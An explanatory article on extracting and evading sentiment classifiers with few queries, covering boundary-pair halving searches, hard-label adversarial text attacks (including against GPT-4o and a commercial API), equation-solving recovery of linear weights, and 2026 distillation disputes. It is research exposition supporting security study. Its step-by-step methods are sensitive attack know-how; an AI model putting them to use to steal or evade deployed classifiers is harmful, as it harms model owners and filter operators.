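# Extracting a sentiment classifier's decision boundary with few queries

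## What is being extracted, and what counts as a tight query budget?

A sentiment classifier is a program that decides whether the opinion in a text is favourable or unfavourable. Companies run them on product reviews, survey replies and customer emails. A company that does not want to train its own can rent one through an API, an interface that lets its software send a text to a provider and get an answer back. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer pays per query and sees only inputs and outputs, not the model's architecture or parameters.

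Someone who collects enough of a classifier's answers can train a second model to imitate it, which researchers call model extraction or model stealing. The classifier under attack is the target, and the imitation is the copy (the literature also uses "substitute", "surrogate" and "extracted model"). The attacker sends texts to the target and trains the copy on the answers. The query budget is the number of texts the attacker may send, which here ranges from tens to hundreds.

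How much an attacker learns from each query depends on the form of the answer. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard labels, which give only the class, from scores, which also give the target's probability for each class. Suppose a target labels two reviews positive, one with probability 0.97 and the other with 0.52. The scores show that the second was nearly labeled negative, but with hard labels the attacker sees only "positive" for both. Some systems reveal only hard labels. For example, if a filter decides which posts appear on a website, an outsider learns its decision by checking whether the post is there.

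### The boundary, in the plane and in text

A simple sentiment classifier might score a text using only two words, adding 2 for every "good" and subtracting 3 for every "dull", and label the text positive if the total is above 0.5 and negative otherwise. Each text can then be plotted as a point on a graph, with the count of "good" (g) on the horizontal axis and the count of "dull" (d) on the vertical axis. The decision boundary is the line 2g − 3d = 0.5, with positive texts to its right and negative texts to its left.

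A text with one "good" and one "dull" has a total of −1, so it is classified as negative. Adding a second "good" raises the total to 1, which makes the text positive. Two texts that are one edit apart and have opposite labels, like these, are called a boundary pair. An attacker who has found one knows that the line passes between the two points, but does not yet know its angle.

A linear classifier is any classifier built this way, with one weight per word and a threshold for the sum. The arithmetic is the same for a realistic one, but its vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, so the graph needs that many axes and the line becomes a flat surface that nobody can draw.

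The picture is misleading in one respect, because a line is continuous but a text can't contain "good" one and a half times. The total in the example is always a whole number, so thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same label to every possible text, and no query can distinguish them.

An image classifier's decision boundary is easier to locate precisely than a text classifier's. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) describe the standard routine in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. The attacker takes an image, finds a second point that gets a different label, and keeps halving the distance between them until the boundary lies within the attacker's chosen tolerance. Ten halvings shrink the gap to about a thousandth of its original length. Stored images are discrete too, since an 8-bit pixel has only 256 levels, but changing one pixel by one level is a tiny step. The smallest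 edit to a text changes a character or a word, and even that can be an enormous step, as when deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning.

Neural classifiers make the geometry harder still, because they do not simply count words. The word "good" can push the result one way in "a good film" and the other way in "no good at all". An encoder, often a public model pretrained on a large body of general text, turns the whole input into a vector of several hundred numbers, and a final layer divides up the space of those vectors. The dividing surface may be quite simple, but the attacker can only send texts, which correspond to scattered points in that space, and has no direct way to choose a text's position.

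### What would count as success

An attacker may care only about the boundary near one text. For example, they may have a review that the target labels negative and want a lightly edited version that it labels positive. On images, attacks with this goal now need far fewer queries than they once did. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the first such attack to rely on hard labels alone needed more than 100,000 queries. When they tested a later attack, RayS, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it needed a median of 328 queries per image to bring the change to each pixel down to 8/255 of its range. A few hundred queries can therefore be enough to find the boundary near a single input, at least where the input is continuous.

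A second goal is a copy that behaves like the target on in-distribution text, meaning the kind of text the target was trained on, such as film reviews for a film-review classifier. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that this covers two aims, which conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. A thief who wants a working classifier for free wants the copy to be right, while someone studying the target in order to attack it later wants the copy to make the same mistakes.

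Each aim has its own measure. Take N test texts, where xᵢ is a text and yᵢ its true label:

Accuracy = (number of texts for which copy(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

Agreement = (number of texts for which copy(xᵢ) = target(xᵢ)) / N

Agreement is the quantity that most papers call fidelity. The true label does not appear in it at all.

A copy's accuracy can differ considerably from its agreement with the target. Suppose the target and the copy each label 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly. If they get the same 100 reviews wrong, they agree on everything. If their errors don't overlap, they give opposite labels to 200 reviews, and agreement is 80%. More generally, with two classes, a target of accuracy a and a copy of accuracy b must agree on at least a + b − 1 of the texts and at most 1 − |a − b|. Two good classifiers will agree on most reviews even if they were trained independently, so high agreement is weak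 evidence of extraction until it is compared with the agreement reached by a model trained without the target's answers.

Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity relative to a distribution of inputs, so the choice of test texts also matters. A copy that matches its target on 95% of film reviews may match it much less often on restaurant reviews, or on texts edited to sit near the boundary.

The most ambitious goal is to recover the target's exact parameters. This is impossible from answers alone for common kinds of neural network, because networks with different weights can give identical answers to every input.

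Most of the relevant experiments use SST-2, IMDB or both, which are public collections of film reviews. SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Richard Socher and colleagues released in 2013. It contains single sentences from reviews, averaging about twenty words, and shorter phrases cut from those sentences, but excludes neutral texts. IMDB, which Andrew Maas and colleagues released in 2011, has 50,000 whole reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. A typical IMDB review is a couple of hundred words long, so an attacker has more words to edit, but each word usually has less effect on the classifier's output.

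Experimenters can also measure agreement more precisely on IMDB than on SST-2. They often test on SST-2's 872 validation sentences because the benchmark that popularized this version withholds its test labels. At 90% agreement, the standard error on 872 sentences is about one percentage point, so a one-point gap between two attacks may well be due to chance. On IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, the standard error is about a fifth of a point.

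Collections like these also supply attackers' query pools, the unlabelled texts from which they choose what to send. They can choose at random, or they can train a rough copy of the classifier early on and then send the texts that the copy classifies with the least confidence, which is called uncertainty sampling. Choosing texts wastefully hardly matters with a budget of 100,000 queries but might with a budget of 100.

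### Why only hundreds of queries?

A budget of hundreds of queries is very small by the field's standards. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of machine learning models, 47 of them on image classifiers. They sort the image attacks' query budgets into bands that include 10,000 to 100,000 and 100,000 to a million. They found the work outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate it.

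The extraction disputes that made news in 2026 involved far more queries. They concern distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, between large language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, alleged that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Google says a single campaign sent its Gemini model over 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, which cites NBC News. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six companies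 of taking billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of exchanges. China's foreign ministry rejected the claims as unfounded, and four of the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story. Anthropic's total is about 32,000 times a budget of 500 queries. Each of those exchanges could also return pages of prose or code, whereas a sentiment classifier that gives only a hard label returns one bit per query.

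Cost does not explain a budget of 500 queries. Amazon's text-analysis service bills in units of 100 characters, with a minimum of three units per request, and the worked examples in AWS's *Amazon Comprehend* price list use a price of $0.0001 per unit. Five hundred short texts come to 1,500 units, or 15 cents, and 500 film reviews of 1,300 characters each would cost 65 cents. Many customers would pay even less, because the first twelve months include 50,000 free units a month.

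Google bills sentiment analysis in units of 1,000 characters, and the first 5,000 units each month are free according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing*, so 500 short texts cost nothing. Beyond that, the page lists a price of one dollar, apparently per unit. An Indonesian version, Google Cloud's *Harga Cloud Natural Language*, lists a tenth of a cent per unit, which suggests that the dollar is for 1,000 units. If so, 500 paid queries cost 50 cents. At prices like these, an attacker has little reason to stop at 500 queries, since 100,000 short texts would cost about 30 dollars at Amazon.

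Rate limits are not a constraint either, at least at these two providers. Google Cloud allows 600 requests a minute and 800,000 a day by default, so the whole budget fits inside a minute. Amazon throttles requests according to how busy its system is and gives no fixed limit, but it accepts 25 texts per batch request, according to AWS's *Guidelines and quotas*, so 500 texts need only 20 requests. A small vendor's trial account might well run out after fifty texts, but the free allowances at Amazon and Google are far larger.

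Detection is a more serious constraint. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on attacks that try to evade classifiers, notes that in security systems an input flagged as bad can trigger rate limits, block lists and human review. According to the paper, even a few hundred such inputs are enough to alert the defenders, and the entire query budget here is about that size.

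Then there are settings in which every query does something in the world. Debenedetti and colleagues put this into a formula. If an attack makes Q queries in all, of which F come back flagged, then

cost = Q × c₀ + F × c₁

where c₀ is the small price of any query and c₁ the much larger price of a flagged one, such as a suspended account. They argue that attack research has attended to Q and neglected F, and in their tests of existing attacks on an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries landed in the class that the attacker was trying to escape. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), which builds on that work, gives an example in which an account is lost after about 5 to 10 flagged posts. If half of 500 queries came back flagged, the attacker would go through somewhere between 25 and 50 accounts.

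These figures come from research on image classifiers and apply only partly to sentiment. A rented sentiment API has no bad class, because "negative" is as normal an answer as "positive" and nobody suspends a customer for receiving it. The comparison is closer when the sentiment classifier is part of another product, such as a shop that publishes favourable reviews at once and sends unfavourable ones to an employee. Every query there is a review under somebody's name, and every negative answer sends the attacker's text to a person. A limit of a few hundred queries, or a few dozen, is realistic for a target like that. For a rented API, it is mostly a condition that researchers impose to find out how much a few answers reveal.

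The shop's classifier would also be the harder of the two to copy with the same number of queries, because the attacker sees only whether the review is posted, not a probability.

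## How does editing a text reveal where the boundary lies?

An attacker who has one text that the target labels positive and another that it labels negative can always find a boundary pair, which is two texts one edit apart with opposite labels. The attacker turns the positive text into the negative one through a series of single edits. Because the label starts positive and ends negative, it must switch at some step, and the texts just before and after that step are a boundary pair.

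*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) turns this argument into a procedure called FindWitness. The attacker has one message that a spam filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can check any other message by sending it to a test account behind the same filter. FindWitness starts from the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match the other message, until the filter's decision changes. In the paper's spam experiments, a feature is typically the presence or absence of a word, so each change adds or removes one word. With n features to change, the search takes at most n queries.

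If an attacker adds only the word "mortgage" to a message and a linear classifier's label changes from legitimate to spam, the weight of "mortgage" must push towards spam. Lowd and Meek call the two versions of the message a sign witness because they reveal the sign of that weight.

Walking the whole path is wasteful, though. The attacker can jump straight to the middle. If the text there is positive, the label must switch somewhere in the second half, and if it is negative, somewhere in the first. Half of the path drops out with each answer, so after k queries a path of n edits has shrunk to about n/2ᵏ. To get down to a single edit takes

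queries = log₂(n), rounded up

which is 4 queries for 16 edits, 8 for 200 and 10 for 1,000. This is the routine that locates an image classifier's boundary, with edits in place of distance. (Lowd and Meek use halving too, but on the values of numerical features, one feature at a time, and not on the path of edits.) At 8 queries each, a budget of 100 buys a dozen boundary pairs between reviews that differ in 200 words, provided the attacker already knows the labels of the reviews at the ends.

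### Sixteen edits, four queries

Take two invented film reviews of 24 words each. The target labels this one positive:

> A delightful film with a gifted cast, sharp jokes, gorgeous music and a plot that always surprises. We laughed often and left happy. Unmissable.

It labels this one negative:

> A dreadful movie with a wooden lead, stale gags, grating songs and a script that never convinces. I yawned loudly and left angry. Unwatchable.

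The reviews differ in 16 words, which the attacker swaps from left to right. The table shows the four texts the attacker sends to the target when searching by halving, with words from the negative review in italics.

| Query | Words swapped | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | A *dreadful movie* with a *wooden lead*, *stale gags*, *grating songs* and a plot that always surprises. We laughed often and left happy. Unmissable. | positive |
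| 2 | 12 | A *dreadful movie* with a *wooden lead*, *stale gags*, *grating songs* and a *script* that *never convinces*. *I* laughed often and left happy. Unmissable. | negative |
| 3 | 10 | A *dreadful movie* with a *wooden lead*, *stale gags*, *grating songs* and a *script* that *never* surprises. We laughed often and left happy. Unmissable. | positive |
| 4 | 11 | A *dreadful movie* with a *wooden lead*, *stale gags*, *grating songs* and a *script* that *never convinces*. We laughed often and left happy. Unmissable. | negative |

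Eight swaps leave the label positive, so it must switch somewhere in the last eight. Twelve swaps make it negative, which narrows the search to swaps nine to twelve, and the remaining two queries identify the swap that changes the label. The boundary pair consists of the texts from queries 3 and 4, which differ only in "surprises" and "convinces". FindWitness, working from left to right, would have needed 11 queries to find this pair. The attacker has seen the target's label for six of the 65,536 possible mixes of these two reviews.

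### What a boundary pair proves

The search uses no information about the target's design, so it would work the same way on a word-counting classifier, a neural network or a human moderator. It needs two texts with opposite labels and a target that always gives the same text the same label. A provider that occasionally returns a wrong label on purpose can therefore disrupt the search.

Because this method assumes little about the target, it also proves little. The pair above shows that replacing "surprises" with "convinces" moves this particular text from positive to negative, but not that "convinces" is a negative word, and in most reviews it is praise. Perhaps the target adds up word weights and "convinces" has a slightly lower weight than "surprises", in which case the swap lowers the total by the same amount in every review. Or perhaps the target is a neural network that treats "never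 convinces" as a unit, and the same swap after "always" would have the opposite effect. Both explanations fit the four labels. To tell them apart, the attacker has to use more queries to try the swap in other contexts.

The word at the switch need not be important either. The labels in the table come from a linear target with invented weights and a threshold of 0. The positive review totals 6.0, and the 16 swaps lower this total, in order, by 2.0, 0.1, 0.9, 0, 0.8, 0.1, 1.1, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 1.2, 0.2, 1.3 and 1.5. The swap that switched the label lowers the total by 0.4, a fifth as much as the change from "delightful" to "dreadful". It switched the label only because earlier swaps had already reduced the total to 0.2. If the attacker had worked from right to left, the label would have switched at the change from "gorgeous" to "grating" instead. Words with large weights are more likely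 to be at the switch, since each covers more of the distance, but the word found there also depends on the order of the edits.

The attacker also can't choose which word the search will land on. To find out whether "convinces" can affect the label at all, they need a text whose label changes when that word is added or removed, and such a text may not exist. For linear classifiers that record only which words are present, Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof gives all the other words whole-number weights, sets the threshold to a whole number t, and gives the chosen word a weight between 0 and 1. The word can then change the label only in a text whose other words' weights add up to exactly t, and choosing numbers from a list to reach a given sum is a well-known hard problem. Practical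 ways of estimating word weights avoid this problem by starting from a boundary pair, where the text is already close to the threshold.

The original argument also requires that the edits actually arrive at the second text. Lowd and Meek attacked two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, and found no witness in 16.3% of the runs on the first and 27.6% on the second. They had allowed the attacker to change only words in the body of the message, but the filters also used other features, which sometimes decided the label. The search could fail in the same way on a shop's sentiment classifier that reads the star rating along with the review. An attacker who rewrites a five-star review word by word into a one-star review, but leaves the five stars in place, may never see the label change.

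### What a score adds

If the target returns scores, the attacker can use them to guess where the label switches instead of always trying the middle. Suppose the target in the example also reports its probability that the review is positive, using the standard conversion p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)). The attacker can then recover the total as ln(p/(1 − p)). The positive review has a probability of 0.9975 and the negative one 0.0110, which correspond to totals of 6.0 and −4.5.

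If the total fell evenly over the 16 swaps, it would reach zero after 16 × 6.0/10.5, or about 9.1 swaps. So the attacker tries nine and gets 0.711, which corresponds to a total of 0.9. A straight line from there to the end of the path crosses zero at about 10.2. Ten swaps give 0.550, still just positive, and eleven give 0.450. This takes three queries, only one fewer than halving. But on a path of 1,000 edits with evenly spread effects, the first or second guess would land near the switch, while halving would need ten queries.

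A score also shows the size of an edit's effect. The totals after ten and eleven swaps are 0.2 and −0.2, so the attacker learns that the eleventh swap lowered the total by 0.4. Hard labels would have shown only the direction of the change. The edit doesn't have to be near the boundary either. Changing "delightful" to "dreadful" in the original positive review leaves the label positive, so a hard label reveals nothing. But the probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.9820, from which the attacker can calculate that the swap lowered the total by 2.0. This depends on the provider reporting enough decimals. Rounded to two places, the first probability would be 1.00, and the attacker could not recover the total.

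### Where text gets in the way

The text in query 1 calls the film dreadful and the songs grating, then reports that everyone left happy, unlike a real review. The target was trained on real reviews, so its behaviour on a mix of a negative and a positive one may not show how it behaves on either kind. A boundary pair found this way is valid, but it may lie on a part of the boundary far from any in-distribution text, which makes it less useful to an attacker who wants a copy that agrees with the target on real reviews.

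The invented reviews are also easier to work with than real ones because they line up word for word. Two IMDB reviews differ in length and sentence structure, so editing one into the other requires inserting and deleting words, and the midpoint may be half of one review joined to half of the other.

Even one-word edits can produce nonsense. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) list some of the altered SST-2 sentences they sent to DistilBERT, a small public language model trained here as a sentiment classifier. After its first word, one sentence reads "found in its ability to spoof both black and white stereotypes equally". The label stayed the same when the first word was "smoothly" or "gently" but changed when it was "warmly". None of the three versions makes sense, yet the "warmly" version passed the study's automatic check for closeness in meaning to the original.

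Another complication is that the label may switch more than once along a path. Consider three edits that turn "The film never bores me" into "The film always thrills nobody", with the labels that a sensible reader would give:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| The film never bores me | positive |
| The film always bores me | negative |
| The film always thrills me | positive |
| The film always thrills nobody | negative |

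Halving still works here, because it always keeps a positive text at one end of the remaining stretch and a negative text at the other. It will find one of the switches but won't reveal the others. It can never find the middle one, where the label goes from negative back to positive, because it always closes in on a switch in the opposite direction. To be sure of finding all of them, the attacker would have to query every text on the path, as in a full walk. A linear target can also produce several switches when some edits raise the total and others lower it.

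Negation complicates the same example, because boundary pairs for "bores" would point in opposite directions after "never" and after "always". *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case, "hard to resist his enthusiasm", which is a compliment even though "hard" and "resist" both sound negative in isolation.

Their method looks for such groups directly. It keeps a few words of the text fixed, changes the others at random, and counts how often the label stays the same. If the label nearly always stays the same, the fixed words are enough to determine it. The method builds the group one word at a time. For one sentence in a collection of film reviews, "great" was not enough, but "great" with "character" was. This gives a better picture of how the target classifies the sentence than a single boundary pair does, but each count needs repeated queries, and Liang and colleagues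 had to limit the share of the query budget used for counting.

### Hard-label attacks on text

Most research on this kind of search has a related goal, which is to find adversarial examples. These are lightly edited texts that a classifier gets wrong even though a person would read them as before. They could, for instance, get a message past a filter. The attacker starts with a single text and has to create one with the opposite label. Usually, the attacker first makes whatever edits change the label, then reduces the change for as long as the new label holds.

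*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an early attack that later ones build on. The program picks 30% of the positions in the text at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms, one after another, until the label changes. It then tries restoring each replaced word on its own. If the new label remains, the program records how similar the result is to the original text. It sorts these candidates by similarity and restores them in turn, stopping when a restoration would bring back the old label. The texts with and without that restoration form a boundary pair. A genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates candidate texts, then improves the result.

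*HQA-Attack* (2024) relies more on the shrinking step, restoring as many original words as possible before it tries anything else. If no remaining replaced word can be restored without undoing the flip, each of those words marks a boundary pair. A review with six replaced words left is then next to the boundary in six directions. This is more than halving finds, but it takes more queries.

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains why it helps to change the review's label first and then test small edits. Swapping words in an ordinary review rarely changes the label, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the classifier's answers. Once the label has changed, small swaps often change it back, and each reversal is evidence about which words matter. The program records these reversals in a table as it runs and uses them to decide which words to restore next. Liang and colleagues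 object that starting from a heavily altered text wastes queries on getting back towards the original, and their own method starts from the original and works outwards.

The table below gives results on sentiment data. Every target is either BERT, a public language model from Google that researchers commonly train further as a classifier, or DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. MR contains film-review snippets of about 20 words, and Yelp contains reviews of restaurants and other businesses, typically 130 to 150 words long.

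| Study | Target and data | Queries allowed per text | Average share of words changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | BERT, IMDB | 2,000 | 3.4% | 81.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | BERT, MR | 100 | 5.9% | 47.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | BERT, SST-2 | 100 | 6.4% | 30.6% |
| Liang and colleagues | BERT, Yelp | 100 | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | DistilBERT, SST-2 | 1,000 | 6.9% | 44.8% |
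| Chen and colleagues | DistilBERT, Yelp | 1,000 | 4.0% | 75.1% |

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates on smaller budgets. Against BERT, its attack succeeded on 90.7% of MR texts with 50 queries each, 97.1% of Yelp reviews with 200 and 87.3% of IMDB reviews with 400. The difference is largely due to what each study counts as a success. Chen and colleagues reject any text with more than 10% of its words changed, and Liang and colleagues also skip candidates that change too large a share. Guo and colleagues cannot have applied such a cap, because their attack changed 14% of the words in MR texts on average, and the older attacks they tested alongside it changed between 22% and 31%.

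All the hard-label attacks in that comparison began with the same random flip and have the same success rate. They differ only in how far they shrank the change afterwards. On IMDB with 400 queries, Guo and colleagues reduced it to 4.2% of the words, about nine words in a typical review, against 14% for the best of the older methods. So reaching the other class takes few queries, and most of the queries are used to keep the text close to the original. An attacker who is mapping the boundary can skip many of those queries, because a boundary pair is useful even if both of its texts are far from the original review.

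The comparison also includes TextFooler, an older attack that uses scores, which did far worse on a small query budget. It succeeded on 13.7% of MR texts with 50 queries and on 73.2% with 150. TextFooler ranks the words by their effect on the score before it replaces any, and on a 20-word text the ranking alone takes a large part of 50 queries. Its poor result comes from how it uses its queries, not from having scores, which an attacker can always ignore.

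None of these attacks requires knowing the type of model. Guo and colleagues also tried theirs on chat models prompted to act as classifiers, and 50 queries were enough to change the label of 71.7% of MR texts on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues tested theirs on Amazon's commercial sentiment service, using 20 IMDB reviews and up to 2,000 queries for each. They changed the label of 15 reviews, taking about six minutes per review. Twenty reviews are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, but the test shows that the method works outside the laboratory.

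The target may be right to change its label when a text is edited. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label samples of 50 altered texts. The volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of the IMDB texts but only 70.4% of the MR ones. Ordinary disagreement about short texts accounts for some of the shortfall on MR, but probably not most of it. GPT-4o's labels matched the true label on 91.5% of the unaltered MR texts and 66.2% of the altered ones. Replacing three words of a 20-word snippet with approximate synonyms often changes what the snippet says, and the target is then correct to change its label. This undermines a claim to have fooled the classifier, but it doesn't affect a search for the boundary, which still lies between the two texts.

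### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had specialists slightly edit texts from standard test collections to change the correct answer. They call the edited versions of a text its contrast set, and describe them as almost the opposite of adversarial examples, where the model's label changes but the correct one does not.

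They also offer a definition of a boundary that suits text, where there is no line to draw. The local decision boundary around a text x is the set of all texts x′ within some distance ε of it, each with its label y′:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

The distance d can be any measure, including the number of edits. Gardner and colleagues use the true labels in their definition, but it works equally well with the labels a target classifier assigns. A boundary pair is then two members of the set that are one edit apart and have different labels. Gardner and colleagues left the choice of distance to the people who wrote the edits.

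In one IMDB example, the original review complains that a film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" with its audience. The edited version says the film "creates a deep connection", and changes the description of its gags from "copious" to "hilarious" and of its premise from "promising" to "perfect". The two reviews share their subject and most of their phrasing, and both read naturally.

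BERT labelled 93.8% of the original IMDB test reviews correctly, but 84.2% of the 488 edited ones. People found the edited reviews no harder, labelling 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edits correctly. BERT labelled both the original and its edited version correctly in 77.8% of pairs.

When BERT labels both reviews in a pair correctly, it gives them opposite labels, so at least 380 of the 488 pairs straddle its boundary. A halving search can start from any of these pairs. Both ends are plausible reviews, and the path between them is short. If ten words differ, four queries finish the search, and the mixtures along the way are less jumbled than those between two unrelated reviews. Writing the pairs takes labour but no queries. Gardner and colleagues' specialists worked without consulting a model and needed one to three minutes per example for most of their collections.

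Pairs that don't straddle the boundary are also informative. If the target gives both reviews the same label, the attacker has learned from two queries that it misses a change of meaning that almost any reader would catch. Gardner and colleagues caution that a wrong answer proves the model's boundary is misplaced near that text, but right answers can't prove it is correctly placed, because nobody can label every nearby text. There is no particular reason to expect a copy trained only on correctly labelled reviews to make the same mistakes as the target, so an attacker who wants the two to agree can use the pairs that the target gets wrong.

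## How many queries recover a classifier that adds up word weights?

A linear classifier is a list of word weights and a threshold, so copying one means finding those numbers. If the target returns scores, one query per word plus one for the threshold is enough. If it returns only labels, each weight takes a dozen queries or more, and if the classifier ignores repeated words, some weights never affect a label.

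### One equation per score

The usual linear classifier that reports a probability is logistic regression. It adds the weights of the words in a text to a constant b and converts the total into a probability p. Reversing the conversion gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where d is the number of words in the vocabulary, wᵢ is the weight of word i, and xᵢ is the number of times it occurs in the text. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a positive label. A text is positive when its log-odds are above zero, so b is the threshold with its sign reversed.

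The attacker wrote the text, so they know every xᵢ, and the score gives them the left-hand side of the equation. The unknowns are the d weights and b. Each query adds one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough if no equation follows from the others.

The simplest texts to send are an empty one and then single words. Suppose the target gives the empty text a probability of 0.55. Every xᵢ is zero for that text, so b = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If "great" gets 0.90, its log-odds are 2.20 and its weight is 2.20 − 0.20 = 2.00. If "dull" gets 0.10, its log-odds are −2.20 and its weight is −2.40.

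The attacker can now predict the score of "great dull", which should be 0.20 + 2.00 − 2.40 = −0.20, or a probability of 0.45. If the target is linear, this query gives no new information, because its equation follows from the other three. But if the target returns 0.20 instead of 0.45, the attacker learns that the target does not simply add up these two weights.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, but 500 queries recover only b and the weights of 499 words. Without other information, the copy has to give every remaining word a weight of zero.

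### Rounded scores

Providers often round their scores, which leaves a range of possible log-odds for each answer:

| Reported probability | Log-odds if rounded to two decimals | Log-odds if rounded to four decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.02 to 0.02 | −0.0002 to 0.0002 |
| 0.90 | 2.14 to 2.25 | 2.197 to 2.198 |
| 0.99 | 4.18 to 5.29 | 4.59 to 4.60 |
| 1.00 | above 5.29 | above 9.90 |

With probabilities rounded to two decimals, the constant b in the example could be anything from 0.18 to 0.22, and the weight of "great" anything from 1.92 to 2.07. The estimates are still good, but the error grows quickly as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so strong words are the hardest to measure on their own.

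The attacker can estimate a strong word's weight more precisely by balancing it with words of the opposite sign. Suppose "masterpiece" has a weight of 5. By itself it scores 0.99, so its weight could be between 3.96 and 5.11. The text "masterpiece dull dull" scores 0.60, and combining that with the earlier answers narrows the range to 4.85 to 5.11.

Rounding can hide the effect of a word with a small weight. A weight of 0.01, for example, moves a probability of 0.50 by only a quarter of a percentage point. If the target counts repeated words, the attacker can repeat the word 20 times in one query, which moves the probability to about 0.55.

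### Extractions from Amazon's service

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested equation solving on logistic regressions they had trained on public data, such as census records and descriptions of mushrooms. For the two-class models, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target on every test input, including inputs chosen at random from the whole feature space. The number of training examples made no difference to the number of queries, because models that use the same features have the same number of weights to find.

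"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" also reports extracting two models from Amazon's machine learning service, both of which the researchers had trained in their own accounts. One extraction took 650 queries and cost 7 cents, and the other took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Both copies matched their targets on every tested input.

Both numbers are higher than a two-class sentiment classifier with the same number of features would need. The 650 queries were for a model that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. It had 64 features, so each class had 65 unknowns, and the attack used one query per unknown. A two-class model with 64 features would need only 65 queries. The 1,485 queries were for a two-class model that predicts income from census data. Amazon had divided the numerical features into bins, and the total includes the searches for the edges of those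 bins.

None of these targets classified text. Tramèr and colleagues expected word-count features to be easy to reverse-engineer too, but they had not tried it. Amazon's service treated any feature missing from a query as zero, so they could isolate a single weight by sending a single feature. An attacker can do the same with a text classifier by sending a single word.

They also tested rounding on models with more than two classes. Rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still did far better than the best attack using only labels.

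### Hard labels and adjustable features

With hard labels, the attacker can no longer see the total but can still find where it crosses the threshold. Lowd and Meek's FindContinuousWeights procedure uses these crossings to measure every weight relative to one chosen weight. It works on linear classifiers whose features can take any value.

One example is the classifier that adds 2 for every "good", subtracts 3 for every "dull" and labels a text positive if the total is above 0.5. We assume for the moment that a text can contain fractions of a word.

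1. The attacker finds two inputs that differ in one feature and have opposite labels, using FindWitness. Here, two "good" and one "dull" give a positive label, while one "good" and one "dull" give a negative one. The attacker makes the weight of "good" the unit of measurement.
2. Halving the interval between one and two "good" shows that the label changes at 1.75.
3. The attacker removes one more "good", leaving 0.75. The text is now short of the threshold by exactly one unit.
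4. The attacker reduces the amount of "dull" until the label changes, which happens when it falls from 1 to 1/3. Removing two-thirds of a "dull" therefore has the same effect as adding one "good", so the weight of "dull" is −1.5 units.

The attacker repeats the last step for every other word. The true weights are 2 and −3, so the ratio is right, but the attacker can't learn the actual sizes from the labels, because doubling every weight and the threshold would leave every label unchanged. A copy doesn't need the actual sizes to reproduce the labels.

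Each weight requires its own search. The attacker doesn't know how large a change is needed, so they double it until the label flips, then keep halving the interval that contains the flip. Suppose a word has a tenth of the unit weight, so the label flips after a change of 10. Trying 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 takes five queries. Narrowing the interval from 8 to 16 down to a width of less than 0.1 takes seven more. That makes 12 queries for a weight accurate to about 1%, so a limit of 500 queries would cover about 40 words.

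The doubling would never end for a word with no weight, so the procedure first tries a very large change in each direction and records a weight of zero if the label stays the same. The attacker has to decide in advance how small a weight is worth finding.

Tramèr and colleagues ran Lowd and Meek's attack on their two-class models and found that it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. A version of uncertainty sampling, repeated over several rounds, needed only 827 to reach over 99% agreement. In this version, the attacker made up the inputs instead of choosing them from a pool. With small query budgets, it also beat Lowd and Meek's attack, which works best only when there are enough queries to search along every feature.

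Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, reduced the number of queries further by choosing each one more carefully. Their algorithm estimates all the weights together instead of one after another. It keeps an approximate description of all the weight lists that fit the answers so far, then constructs an input whose label will rule out many of them. For a linear classifier with 64 features, it recovered the weights almost exactly from 900 hard labels, or about 14 queries per weight. (With the true and recovered weights each scaled to length 1, the distance between them was at most 0.0001.)

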